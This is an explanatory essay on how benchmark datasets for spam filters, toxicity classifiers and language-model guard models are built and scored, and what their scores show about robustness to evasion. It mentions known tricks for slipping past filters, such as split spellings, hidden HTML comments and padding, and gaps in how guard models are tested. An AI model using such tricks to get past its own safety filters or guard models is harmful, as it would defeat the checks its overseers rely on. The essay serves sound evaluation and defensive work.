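# Benchmark datasets for text classifiers and what they can show about robustness to evasion

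## What a test score says about a text filter

A text filter is a program that lets some messages through and blocks or flags the rest. Email providers use text filters to catch spam (unwanted bulk messages), as opposed to legitimate messages, which are called ham. Social platforms use them to catch abuse, and AI companies use them to screen the requests sent to language models and the answers that come back. A filter that screens a language model in this way is called a guard model. Most filters today are text classifiers, whose rules a training program derives from examples that people have labelled.

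Researchers compare text filters on benchmarks, which are fixed datasets of labelled texts with a scoring rule. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but they don't capture how spammers rewrite their messages when a filter stops them. Whether a good score on fixed texts means anything against people who rewrite theirs depends first on what the score measures.

### How a classifier gets its score

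To build a classifier, a developer collects messages, labels each one as unwanted or harmless, and holds some out of training. The training program turns each remaining text into numbers, which are word counts in older spam filters and long vectors computed by a neural network in newer ones. It then adjusts the weights of a formula until the output is high for most unwanted texts and low for most harmless ones. In a word-count filter, anyone can inspect the weights and see, for example, that "refinance" raises the output and a colleague's name lowers it.

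The output is a number, so the operator still has to choose a threshold and flag every text that scores above it. A low threshold catches more spam and also more ham. To grade the filter, the developer runs it on the held-out texts and compares its verdicts with their labels, which serve as the gold standard whether or not they are right. Four measures come up again and again:

- The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the filter flags.
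- The false negative rate is the share of unwanted texts that it misses.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are unwanted.
- AUC is the probability that a random unwanted text gets a higher score than a random harmless one. It needs no threshold.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide. If 5% of mail is spam, a filter that never flags anything is 95% accurate. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" Spam Filtering*, also objected to accuracy because the two kinds of error do different amounts of harm. A missed advertisement is a slight irritation, but a lost legitimate message can be a disaster, and only the recipient knows how large the difference is. Researchers of that period set their thresholds largely by intuition. The organisers of the 2003 Data Mining Cup, a student-friendly contest in spam detection, capped the false positive rate at 1%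 and gave no reason for the figure.

AUC avoids the choice of threshold, but two filters with the same AUC can perform very differently when false positives are limited. Suppose one filter scores 2% of spam below all ham and the rest of the spam above all ham. Its AUC is 0.98, and it can catch 98% of spam without flagging any legitimate messages. A second filter scores 2% of ham above all spam and the rest of the ham below all spam. Its AUC is also 0.98, but under a 1% cap on false positives it catches no spam.

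### The same filter in different mail

If a filter has a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 5%, its precision depends heavily on what share of the messages it receives are unwanted.

| Share unwanted | Unwanted texts caught | Harmless texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 of 500,000 | 5,000 of 500,000 | 99.0% |
| 5% | 47,500 of 50,000 | 9,500 of 950,000 | 83.3% |
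| 0.05% | 475 of 500 | 9,995 of 999,500 | 4.5% |

The filter is the same in every row. The last row uses a prevalence found in real data. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-harm content makes up 0.05% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. At that prevalence, a guard model that looks excellent on a benchmark split evenly between harmful and harmless texts would raise about 21 false alarms for every harmful text it caught.

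The proportion of spam varies widely, both across benchmarks and in real mail. Fawcett cites a count in which spam made up between 16.6% and 88.2% of the research datasets. In one user's inbox, the daily share ranged from 32% to 90% within a month. These differences can change which filter ranks higher. Suppose a false positive counts as ten errors and a miss as one, and a more cautious filter than the one above flags 0.1% of ham and misses 10% of spam. In a thousand messages of which 80% are spam, the weighted error total is 60 for the first filter and 82 for the cautious one. At 40% spam, the totals are 80 and 46, so the cautious filter does better.

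Misses need the same correction. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the failure rate in each category by how often that category turns up in real use. The language model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 84.8% of sexual ones on the benchmark they used, which looks like a modest gap. But sexual content was more than a hundred times as common in WildChat, so by their formula the model would let through roughly 800 times as many such requests. (The figure they print for sexual content is lower and does not follow from the formula; 800 is the recomputed ratio.)

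### Three quantities that share the name "error"

The table above assumes that the two error rates stay constant as the proportions change. This holds only if new spam still resembles the spam in the test set. Fawcett's word counts from one archive of 2002 spam show how quickly spam changes. The words "nigeria" and "beneficiary" predicted little until the eighteenth week of the year, when they surged with a wave of bank-transfer scams.

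Let f be the filter, x a text and y its correct label. Let 1{…} equal 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 when it is false. D is the distribution, or source, of the benchmark's texts, and D′ is some other source, such as next year's mail. A(x) is the set of alterations of an unwanted text x that an attacker can make.

| Quantity | Formula | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error on the benchmark's distribution | E[1{f(x) ≠ y}], with (x, y) from D | Score held-out texts from D |
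| Expected error on a different distribution | E[1{f(x) ≠ y}], with (x, y) from D′ | Collect and label texts from D′ |
| Worst-case error | E[max over x′ in A(x) of 1{f(x′) ≠ y}], with x an unwanted text from D | Search A(x) for a text that passes |

An ordinary benchmark score estimates the quantity in the top row well. With 1,000 held-out spam messages and a 5% miss rate, the 95% interval is about 1.4 percentage points either way. Moving from D to D′ is distribution shift, and the expected error on one does not bound the expected error on the other. The new texts may be harder or easier to classify, and only a sample of them can show which.

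Worst-case error is the share of unwanted messages for which at least one permitted version gets past the filter, even if the filter would stop all the others. The unchanged message is always a permitted version, so worst-case error is at least as high as the ordinary false negative rate. It can be 100% for a filter whose false negative rate on the benchmark is 1%.

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) compare estimates of average and worst-case loss for image classifiers, where the permitted alterations are small changes to pixels. They point out that the average loss on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of expected loss, whereas the loss under any particular attack is biased downwards as an estimate of the worst case. Reducing that bias requires a better search for damaging alterations rather than more test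 data.

### Why a fixed list of attacks cannot certify a filter

Many robustness tests are published lists of unwanted texts with altered versions of each. Let L(x) be the listed versions of a text x, and let A(x) be all the alterations of x that the attacker could make. If the attacker could make every listed version, then any successful evasion in L(x) is also in A(x). The share of messages for which the list contains a successful evasion is therefore at most the worst-case error on the same messages.

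Suppose a tester prepares 20 rewrites for each of 100 spam messages and finds that 12 messages get past the filter in at least one version. The worst-case error on those messages is then at least 12% and could be as high as 100%. If no rewrite had got through, the tester would have learned only that the filter catches these 2,000 texts, and the lower bound would be zero.

If 300 attack texts drawn at random from some process all fail to get past a filter, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the process succeeds less than about 1% of the time. But a 1% success rate can still be enough for a spammer. Someone who sends 300 independent variants, each with a 1% chance of passing, has a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

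A classifier can be much less accurate against the best available attack than against the one a tester tried. Uesato and colleagues used a stronger search method to attack several published defences for image classifiers. One defence's accuracy fell from 75% in the original style of test to 0%, and another's fell from 75% to under 10%. A third, which had been trained on attack images, had an accuracy of 47%, and the new attack did not lower it substantially. The weaker attacks had made the two less robust defences look better than the more robust one. The sizes of these drops do not carry over to text, because the attacks relied on following the classifier's gradients smoothly, as is possible with images. But for text too, accuracy against the best attack can be no higher than accuracy against the attack tested.

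A tester can also err before the search begins by permitting too few of the alterations an evader could make. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) treats this as a separate error, which makes the test underestimate the true risk even if the search within the permitted set is perfect.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) observes that any attack procedure that ignores the particular filter under test defines another distribution of texts, which the defender can sample and train on. A published list of attacks is therefore best understood as a test on a different distribution, D′, supplied by whoever compiled the list. Such a test is useful for finding failures and for comparing filters on known tricks, but its result is not a worst-case figure.

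### Saying who the attacker is

Worst-case error has no value without a specified A(x), the set of texts the attacker may send in place of x. If the attacker may send anything, every filter that lets some text through has a worst-case error of 100%, so the number is useless. A threat model sets limits by specifying what attackers want, what they know, what they may change and what resources they have.

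The usual terms for an attacker's knowledge come from security research. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and a black-box attacker as one with little or none, who may still be able to submit texts and see the filter's verdicts. Gray-box attackers fall in between. White-box tests assume more knowledge than most spammers have, but evaluators run them because they probe the worst case. The number of attempts also matters, because a sender who can test many drafts against a copy of the filter poses a different threat from one who gets a single attempt per account.

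Spammers can change more of a message than most of the academic literature assumes. Gilmer and colleagues found that more than fifty papers on defending classifiers assumed an attacker who receives a random example and may alter it only slightly. They could not find one convincing real case in which an attacker needed the altered example to be indistinguishable from the original. A spammer can write the message from scratch, as long as it still delivers the advertisement, and his readers will tolerate obvious alterations. Fawcett collected examples such as "v.ia.g.ra", words with invisible HTML comments in the middle, and messages padded with ordinary English to mislead word statistics.

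A test that changes a few words in a given message therefore covers a small part of what a spammer can do. Even the worst-case formula above overstates the filter's robustness against a spammer who doesn't care which advertisement gets through, because it averages over starting messages he could discard. Its assumptions better fit an abuser who wants to send one specific insult to one specific person.

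Gilmer and colleagues note that an imperfect malware detector can still be useful if it relies on features that take a lot of effort to alter. The same is true of email filters. If a person needs ten minutes to rewrite each message to get past the filter, the labor would ruin a business that sends a million messages a day, but it would hardly hinder a fraudster with one rich target.

### What has to hold before a score supports a claim

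A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures what people say it measures. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks and warned that a high score may be irrelevant or misleading when construct validity is low. Repeatable scores do not ensure validity, because a benchmark can return the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is supposed to cover, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out.

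In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks to check whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank the models alike. Safety benchmarks often did not. Among "safety detection" benchmarks, the group closest to text filtering, correlations between rankings were often near zero or negative. The scoring format (multiple choice, exact match, or a language model as judge) predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than their shared subject did. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement need not mean the benchmarks are badly built, since a concept like safety may have several sides. Either way, a filter that ranks well on one benchmark may rank poorly on another.

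Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, looked for a single tendency to refuse harmful requests in the HELM Safety leaderboard. Three of the four relevant datasets no longer separated the 81 models, which passed 92% to 94% of the items on average. On the fourth, HarmBench, a statistical model predicted unseen responses clearly worse when it gave each language model one overall refusal ability than when it gave each one separate abilities for direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text. This finding applies to HELM's scoring of HarmBench, which uses two language models as judges. Still, a filter's single "robustness" score, averaged over misspellings, paraphrases and padding, may also combine separate abilities.

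Stewart and colleagues use a scheme from measurement research that carries over well. The data are the item-by-item results. The claim is what somebody wants to conclude from them, and the warrant is whatever licenses the step from one to the other. For a filter, the data might be that it flagged 97% of the altered texts in a benchmark, and the claim that people who try to evade it will mostly fail. The warrant then needs at least four links:

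1. The labels are correct. Label noise, meaning errors in the gold standard, can penalise a filter for being right.
2. The texts resemble those the filter will meet. A dataset stitched together from several sources may contain source shortcuts, features that give away where a text came from and hence its label, and a classifier can score well on those alone.
3. The alterations are valid. An altered text must still deserve its original label and still do its sender's work. If a rewrite of a scam no longer tells the victim where to send money, it lies outside A(x), and counting it as a successful evasion can push the measured error above the true worst case.
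4. The attacker is realistic, with the knowledge, freedom and budget of the people the operator worries about. For a claim about a new defence this includes adaptive attacks, which somebody designs against that defence in particular.

Benchmarks are least able to provide the fourth link. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 89% use fixed data and 81% cover only risks that their designers had defined in advance. They suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment. This is sound for worst-case error on the same messages, provided the alterations are valid and the labels correct, but not for the average error rate in daily use, since ordinary traffic may well be easier to classify than the benchmark's texts.

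## How the public datasets were put together

What a benchmark's makers were free to publish strongly affects how closely it resembles the messages a filter will meet. Publishing spam poses few problems because its senders want as many readers as they can get, but ham (legitimate email) is private. In *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, Cormack (2006) remarks that capturing all the mail a person receives is simple, but getting permission to publish it from that person and everyone who wrote to them is nearly impossible. Dataset makers therefore have to choose between an artificial collection that anyone can download and a more realistic one that stays private.

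Most public email datasets combine legitimate email (ham) from sources where privacy was no obstacle with spam from other sources. The two classes therefore differ in origin as well as in whether recipients wanted the messages, so a classifier can use a source shortcut, telling the classes apart by where the messages came from.

### Mailing lists, shared inboxes and Enron

The ham in Ling-Spam, from 2000, comes from the archives of the Linguist list, a mailing list about linguistics, and includes no private mail. The spam comes from one researcher's inbox. Nobody had to label the messages one by one, since moderators kept spam off the list. *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, by Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, describes how the compilers cleaned the messages. They removed the text that the list's server had added to the ham, and they removed attachments, HTML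 tags and same-day duplicates from the spam. This made the messages easier to process but erased some of the evidence of evasion. Testing a filter on Ling-Spam can't show how it handles the invisible HTML comments that Fawcett found inside words.

The compilers acknowledged that the Linguist messages are more topic-specific than an ordinary inbox. They noted that the list also carries job postings, software announcements and flame-like replies, and they considered the corpus good enough for preliminary conclusions until a better one was available. That seems fair for a first benchmark. But in Ling-Spam, a word like "phonology" almost proves that a message is legitimate, and learning this doesn't help a filter sort an accountant's mail.

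*Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, a second paper on the same corpus by Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, mentions another way to protect privacy, which is to publish personal mail folders in encoded form. The encoding replaces each word with a number, so a filter can still count words but nobody can read the messages. Nobody can misspell or paraphrase them either, so such a corpus is useless for most tests of evasion.

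The developers of SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, released the SpamAssassin corpus in the early 2000s. In *AURA*, a paper on a new email filter, Berjawi, Fahs and Khatoun (2026) count 4,150 ham and 1,897 spam messages in it, drawn from personal and shared inboxes. According to the compilers' notes, the ham consists of newsletters, messages that people had posted in public, and messages whose senders knew they might be published. The compilers also masked some addresses and host names. They sorted the ham into "easy" and "hard" folders. The hard folder holds legitimate mail with the coloured HTML and sales talk typical of spam, which makes the corpus more demanding than Ling-Spam. But limiting the ham to mail that could be published leaves out medical letters, bank correspondence and most private mail, which people would least like a filter to lose.

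Researchers gained a much larger supply of real ham after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission investigated the company and made its employees' mail folders public, without the consent of the employees or their correspondents.

Enron-Spam, released in 2006, consists of six datasets, each pairing one Enron employee's ham with newer spam. The spam comes from traps (addresses set up to attract it), the SpamAssassin project and the inbox of one of the compilers. *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes*, the paper that introduced the datasets, calls them more realistic than earlier benchmarks because they keep each class's messages in chronological order and imitate the changing proportion of spam that a user receives. The compilers dropped spam in non-Latin scripts because the Enron ham contained none, so the script alone would have identified those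 messages as spam. They evidently knew that a classifier could use differences between the sources as a shortcut, but removing this difference did not make the ham and spam sources alike.

### The TREC spam corpora

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation run by NIST, included a track for spam filters from 2005 to 2007. The track's public corpora are larger and better documented than earlier ones. In *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*, Cormack and Lynam explain how they built the first from the Enron files.

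Cormack and Lynam began with a ready-made digest of the files but rejected it. Many of its files did not appear to be emails, and whoever prepared it had deleted headers, markup and attachments and replaced the original message IDs with synthetic ones. They went back to the commission's release, which held more than a million messages and files from 150 employees. About 100,000 of these were emails with headers. The 43,000 emails that had a "Received:" line became the core of the corpus, because mail servers add that line in transit and its presence indicated that the headers were more or less complete.

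The recipients were not available to say which messages they had wanted, and reading 43,000 emails is tedious and invites mistakes. Cormack and Lynam therefore used filters to decide which messages a person should look at:

1. They ran one filter, SpamAssassin, over the messages without telling it any answers. Its verdicts became the first draft of the labels.
2. They ran a filter again, this time giving it the current label of each message after it had made its guess.
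3. A person examined every message on which the filter and the current label disagreed, and corrected the label if it was wrong.
4. They repeated the second and third steps with other filters (Bogofilter, SpamProbe and CRM114).

About 5% of the Enron messages turned out to be spam.

Virus Bulletin (2006), a trade magazine on malware and spam, summarised the method as starting with filters and having people judge the messages on which the filters disagreed. This saves a great deal of labour, but if a spam message was disguised well enough to fool every filter, no person looked at it and it stayed in the corpus as ham. A better filter that caught it later would have been marked wrong. Using several filters of different designs makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

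The human judges had a harder problem, because the text of a message often does not determine its label. The track defined spam as unwanted mail sent indiscriminately by someone with no current relationship with the recipient. Androutsopoulos and colleagues had made the same point about Ling-Spam, arguing that a message is spam because it is mass-mailed blindly, and that text classification works only because spam also tends to have its own style and topics. In the Enron mail, Cormack and Lynam first labelled many betting-pool announcements, stock tips and religious mailings as spam and then changed them to ham. They built a search tool that let the judge find all the messages from one sender and label them as a group. If a sports pool was clearly by subscription, all its messages were labelled ham.

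The corpus retains the difficult cases. Cormack argues that deleting messages because they are hard to classify introduces an unacceptable bias, and that such errors tend to make filters look better than they are.

The Enron mail contained little spam, so Cormack and Lynam added about 50,000 spam messages they collected in 2005. They altered the headers so that the messages appeared to have reached Enron's mail server between the summers of 2001 and 2002. They also replaced the real recipients' names and addresses in the headers and message bodies with those of Enron employees. The corpus contains 92,189 messages, according to the University of Waterloo's *About the 2005 TREC Public Spam Corpus*.

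The added messages had to be well disguised. Apart from the small amount of spam already in the Enron folders, every message from Enron was ham and every added message was spam, so a classifier that recognised only a message's origin would have been right more than 95% of the time. To look for giveaways, the compilers ran SpamAssassin and Bogofilter on the corpus and inspected the dictionaries the filters had built. They found and removed a handful, such as incorrect uses of daylight saving time and wrong server software versions. Cormack had feared that some filter would detect the forgery, but he concluded from the results that none had.

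Few later compilers have checked their data as carefully. But the check could only find clues that those two filters stored as words or fragments, and a neural classifier that processes whole passages may pick up others. Editing headers also could not remove differences in subject, such as those between a pill advertisement with an Enron employee's name inserted and a memo about gas contracts.

The compilers also published four smaller versions of the corpus with different proportions of ham and spam, so that researchers could vary the mix without changing the sources. One keeps all the ham and a quarter of the spam, which lowers spam from 57% to 25% of the messages.

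For the English corpus of 2006, the track's organisers collected 14,000 messages with complete headers from the web. Judges and filters labelled them by the same method and found about 1,000 spam messages. The organisers then added spam from May 2006, pairing each spam message with a ham message and rewriting the spam's header to match the recipient, mail server and period. Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* gives the amount of added spam as about 38,000 messages, but its table lists only 24,912 spam messages in the whole corpus. The 38,000 figure is probably a mistake, since it is close to the corpus's total of 37,822 messages.

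The Chinese corpus of 2006 took its ham from a mailing list and its spam from a spam trap in the same internet domain. The organisers removed signature files, some kinds of HTML and other structural elements that appeared in only one class. Trial runs still showed that the corpus was "quite easy to classify". Chinese spam of the time may have been easy to recognise, but differences between the two sources could also have made the classes easy to separate, and a high score doesn't show which explanation is correct.

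According to Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2007 Public Corpus*, the 2007 corpus consists of every message that reached one server between 8 April and 6 July 2007. NIST's *Proceedings* describe its gold standard as human-adjudicated. Ham and spam arrived at the same server in the same months, so nobody had to forge dates or recipients. Berjawi and colleagues note that some of the accounts were honeypots (spam traps). If those accounts received little besides spam, the recipient's address could still be a clue to a message's class, but this is a smaller problem than having ham and spam from different decades.

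Privacy remained a problem after public release. Anyone who downloads the 2005 corpus must accept the University of Waterloo's *Agreement for use of the 2005 TREC Public Spam Corpus*, which limits use to research and development, allows only small excerpts in publications and prohibits disclosing personal information. The 2006 corpora also come with a usage agreement, according to the University of Waterloo's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Public Corpora*.

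| Corpus | Ham | Spam | Where the labels came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Spam | 2,412 from a linguistics list | 481 from one inbox | The source of each message |
| SpamAssassin | 4,150 from personal and shared inboxes | 1,897 from personal and shared inboxes | The project's own sorting |
| Enron-Spam | 16,545 from six Enron employees | 17,171 from traps and other collections | The source of each message |
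| TREC 2005 | 39,399 from Enron | 52,790, mostly from a 2005 archive | Filters and people in turn |
| TREC 2006, English | 12,910 from the web | 24,912, mostly from May 2006 | Filters and people in turn |
| TREC 2006, Chinese | 21,766 from a mailing list | 42,854 from a spam trap | The source, then trial runs |
| TREC 2007 | 25,220 from one server | 50,199 from the same server | Human adjudication |

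### Text messages, online comments and prompts

Text messages are as private as email, and the SMS Spam Collection solves the problem in much the same way. The collection has 4,827 ham and 747 spam messages and is available from the machine-learning repository of the University of California, Irvine (UCI). Its compilers copied 425 of the spam messages by hand from a British website where people complained about unwanted texts. They took 3,375 of the ham messages from a research corpus in Singapore, whose contributors, mostly students, knew that their texts would become public. The rest came from a doctoral thesis and an older SMS corpus.

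As a result, much of the spam contains prices in pounds and British phone numbers, while much of the ham is in Singaporean English, with particles such as "lah" and "lor". A filter can do well on this collection by distinguishing British messages from Singaporean ones. How much a classifier relies on this has to be tested separately, because overall accuracy doesn't measure it.

Abusive comments are easier to publish in a dataset than email because people posted them in public. The compilers of toxicity datasets could therefore take both abusive and non-abusive comments from one website, which prevents a classifier from separating the two simply by recognizing which site a comment came from. But abuse is rare, so the compilers had to search for it, and their search methods affected which abusive comments they found.

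The Wikipedia dataset comes from talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, who published it in 2017, had roughly 116,000 comments each judged by about ten crowd workers for personal attacks. Random sampling would have turned up few attacks, so they took about two thirds of the comments from users whom moderators had blocked for personal attacks, choosing comments made around the time of the block. Because this favoured people whom moderators had caught, abusers who are skilled at avoiding notice are less likely to appear in the dataset. Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation tools, later used talk-page comments for a public competition with about 160,000 training examples and six labels, including threats and insults.

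Civil Comments was a comment system for news sites that closed at the end of 2017. Its makers publicly released about two million comments. Jigsaw hired crowd workers to rate them, and a comment's toxicity score is the fraction of its raters who called it toxic. Most classifiers are trained to treat a score of one half or more as toxic, which discards information about how much the raters disagreed. The system had asked users to rate other people's comments for civility before posting their own, so they knew that other users would rate what they wrote. That may have made the abuse milder or more indirect than on an unmoderated site.

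Keyword sampling more directly limits what a dataset can show about evasion. In 2017 Thomas Davidson and colleagues took a list of words and phrases from Hatebase, an online dictionary of hate speech, and searched Twitter for users who had posted them. They then drew about 25,000 of those users' tweets that contained terms on the list. At least three crowd workers labeled each tweet as hate speech, merely offensive language or neither. By majority vote, most of the tweets were offensive and only about 5% were hate speech. This method is efficient and forces a classifier to distinguish hateful uses of a word from other uses. But it misses writers who misspell a slur or replace it with a code word that isn't on the list, so the dataset excludes a large share of the people who try to evade keyword filters.

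Guard models need examples of harmful requests to chatbots, and compilers have obtained them in three main ways. One is to collect what users typed. ToxicChat (2023) contains about 10,000 prompts from a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna. An existing toxicity detector cleared the least suspicious prompts and people labelled the rest, so any harmful prompts the detector cleared are labelled harmless, a problem similar to the one with the TREC labels. Real prompts show what people ask for, but they can be published only if users have agreed, and users who know the site records their prompts may hold back.

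Other compilers write the requests themselves or have a language model write them, which removes the privacy problem. AdvBench, also from 2023, is a list of about 500 harmful instructions generated with a language model. It has no harmless class, so testers have to add harmless prompts from elsewhere to measure false positives. If those prompts are rambling human questions, a classifier can easily tell them from AdvBench's short machine-written commands by style. WildGuardMix (2024) combines the approaches. Most of its roughly 87,000 training items are synthetic, with labels from the language model GPT-4, while people labelled its separate test set of about 1,700 items. The dataset includes harmless prompts on sensitive subjects and harmful prompts disguised as something else, so subject matter alone is a less reliable guide to the label.

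### When the source gives away the label

A recent phishing benchmark shows how much a classifier can gain from recognizing which collection an email came from. Phishing emails impersonate a trusted sender to obtain passwords or money. Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a detector in *PhishSigma++* that checks relations between parts of an email, such as whether the sender's domain matches the links. They tested it on 29,142 emails, half benign and half malicious. The malicious half combines two phishing collections, Nazario and Phishing Pot, with the spam folder of SpamAssassin. The benign half comes from Enron and SpamAssassin.

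| Source | Label | Emails | PhishSigma++ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | Benign | 11,419 | 99.7% |
| Phishing Pot | Malicious | 7,893 | 98.9% |
| Nazario | Malicious | 4,818 | 99.1% |
| SpamAssassin | Benign | 3,152 | 89.1% |
| SpamAssassin | Malicious | 1,860 | 73.4% |

A rule that calls an email benign if it comes from Enron and malicious otherwise would correctly classify all 11,419 Enron emails and all 14,571 malicious emails. It would misclassify only the benign SpamAssassin emails, giving an accuracy of 89.2% (25,990 out of 29,142). A rule that also called every SpamAssassin email benign would reach 93.6%. Shang and colleagues do not report these figures, which follow from the composition of the dataset.

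Neither rule uses any knowledge of phishing, but both compare well with the classifiers in the study. A naive Bayes filter (a word-count method) that Shang and colleagues retrained on the corpus reached 88.4%, two publicly available neural classifiers reached 87.2% and 93.7%, and PhishSigma++ reached 96.8%. The two neural classifiers had been trained elsewhere and could not have learned the sources of this corpus, so their scores are not evidence that they used a shortcut. But the comparison does show that 90% accuracy on this dataset is a much weaker result than it sounds.

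The breakdown by source gives some reason to suspect that PhishSigma++ itself relied on where an email came from. Its accuracy is about 99% on the three sources that each contain only one label. It is about 83% on SpamAssassin, the only source with both labels and therefore the only one where the source does not determine the label. SpamAssassin supplies 17% of the emails and, by the figures in the table, more than 80% of the errors.

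Another explanation, from Shang and colleagues, is that SpamAssassin holds older commercial and bulk mail on different topics from the rest. This is also plausible, since ordinary advertising should be harder for a detector built around fake logins and mismatched links to classify. The detector also learned more than which source an email came from. Calling every SpamAssassin email benign would give an accuracy of 63% within that collection, well below the detector's 83%. Many of the relations it relies on also make sense as signs of phishing, such as a mismatch between the sender and the links.

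Some of its other features are more worrying. Message-ID domains, the name of the mail program and the chain of "Received:" lines can all differ between archives because of how somebody collected or cleaned the mail. The Enron digest that Cormack and Lynam rejected had synthetic message IDs and missing headers. If the Enron mail in this study came from a similar release, a classifier could have recognised it without using the body text. Shang and colleagues warn that their method of testing may overestimate performance on new mail if source and label are correlated, as they are for more than four fifths of the emails in this corpus.

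One quick check would be to train a classifier on the detector's own features to tell Enron ham from SpamAssassin ham. Both are benign, so the classifier could succeed only by using differences between the sources. If it succeeded easily, the features would contain enough information for the detector to use an email's source as a shortcut, but showing that it did so would take a further test.

### Old corpora in new papers

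Researchers still use these datasets regularly because they are free, familiar, already labelled and allow comparison with earlier papers, though almost all the mail in them is at least fifteen years old. All the benign mail in the PhishSigma++ study comes from Enron and SpamAssassin. In the teaching study *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a neural classifier on the SMS Spam Collection and reported 98.75% accuracy on a test set of 558 messages, 71 of them spam. A filter that flagged nothing would have been 87% accurate on that set, and one more missed spam message would have lowered the detection rate by 1.4 percentage points.

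Berjawi and colleagues assembled eight email collections to train and test their filter. Six contain real mail: the three English TREC corpora, SpamAssassin, and two sets from filtering contests in 2008 and 2010. The other two contain synthetic, machine-written messages. Before cleaning, the real collections made up about two thirds of the 378,038 messages, and none of their mail is more recent than 2010. The filter could have learned newer email wording only from the synthetic messages or from the general text used to train its underlying language model.

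The same paper shows how knowledge about a dataset can get lost. It describes the TREC 2005 corpus as mail from a live server and doesn't mention the Enron files or the rewritten headers. It describes the 2006 corpus as messages from user accounts and honeypots, but the track's overview says the ham came from the web. A reader who relied on the newer descriptions would think both corpora are more natural than they are and have no reason to look for traces of the editing.

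To test the filter on unfamiliar mail, Berjawi and colleagues held back two collections of phishing and spam-trap messages from 2015 to 2025 and paired each with ham from Enron. The unwanted messages were new to the filter, but the ham came from the same company as all 39,399 ham messages in TREC 2005, on which the filter had trained. The description of the datasets mentions no check for messages that appear in both the test ham and TREC 2005. Duplicates would be contamination, the presence of test texts in the training data. Even without duplicates, these tests are weak evidence of how often the filter would flag legitimate mail from an unfamiliar organisation. The ham also dates from around 2001 and the unwanted messages from 2015 or later, so any sign of the decade in which a message was written helps to separate the classes.

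## What relabelling and inspection found in the datasets

The method used to label the TREC 2005 emails could mislabel well-disguised spam as ham. Finding out how many labels were wrong required classifying the emails again.

### Volunteers re-sort the TREC corpus

Graham-Cumming opened a website in April 2006 to check the TREC labels (*SpamOrHam*, 2006). Each visitor saw a random message, both as a picture of how it looked in Outlook and as raw text with headers, and voted spam, ham or not sure. Visitors cast about 207,000 votes on 81,013 messages. The votes matched the TREC label for 92% of the messages, contradicted it for 4% and cancelled out for the other 4%.

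Graham-Cumming looked through some of the votes that contradicted the corpus labels and found that the voters were often wrong. They called electronic greeting cards and an airline's marketing mail spam, and many took a forged PayPal message for a real one. They also caught errors in the corpus, such as a legitimate message to an alumni list that was labelled spam. His guess that people misjudge up to 2% of messages turned out to be far too low.

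Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, used the votes to study how label errors affect test scores. They kept the 80,476 messages with at least two votes and drew two votes at random for each. One served as the kind of label an email provider gets from its users, and the other as an independent check. They cite an error rate of 6.7% for the volunteers. Their own estimate of the random error is 5.2%, which follows roughly from how often the two votes conflicted. Two volunteers who each err independently at a rate r disagree at a rate of 2r(1 − r). The votes disagreed on 10% of messages, so r is about 5%.

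Cormack and Kołcz define a message's true class as the one most such volunteers would choose if the supply of them were endless. This definition suits a study of random error but not of evasion. If the PayPal forgery fooled more than half of the volunteers, it would count as ham, and a filter that caught it would be marked wrong.

### What wrong labels do to a nearly perfect filter

Let e be a filter's true error rate, l the error rate of the labels, and b the share of messages on which both are wrong. With two classes, the filter disagrees with the label exactly when one is wrong and the other is right, so the measured error is e + l − 2b. Cormack and Kołcz give an example in which the labels have an error rate of 6%, and compare a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% to one with a rate of 1%.

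| How the errors overlap | b | Measured error if e = 0.5% | Measured error if e = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All filter errors fall on mislabelled messages | e | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Filter and label errors are independent | e × l | 6.44% | 6.88% |
| No filter errors fall on mislabelled messages | 0 | 6.5% | 7.0% |

If the filter's errors and the label errors are independent, the formula becomes e(1 − l) + l(1 − e). For the better filter this is 0.47% + 5.97%, so nearly all of its measured error comes from the labels.

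If all the errors of both filters fall on mislabelled messages, the filter that makes twice as many errors gets the better score. If the filters' errors are independent of the labelling errors, the better filter still scores higher, but by only 0.44 points, and in a test of 1,000 messages chance moves each score by about 1.5 points either way. A reported gain from 99.2% to 99.5% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a better filter unless the label error rate is well below 1% or the tester has examined the disputed messages.

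A scam disguised well enough to fool the person labelling it is also more likely to fool a filter. If both mistake it for a legitimate message, the test counts the filter's error as a correct answer.

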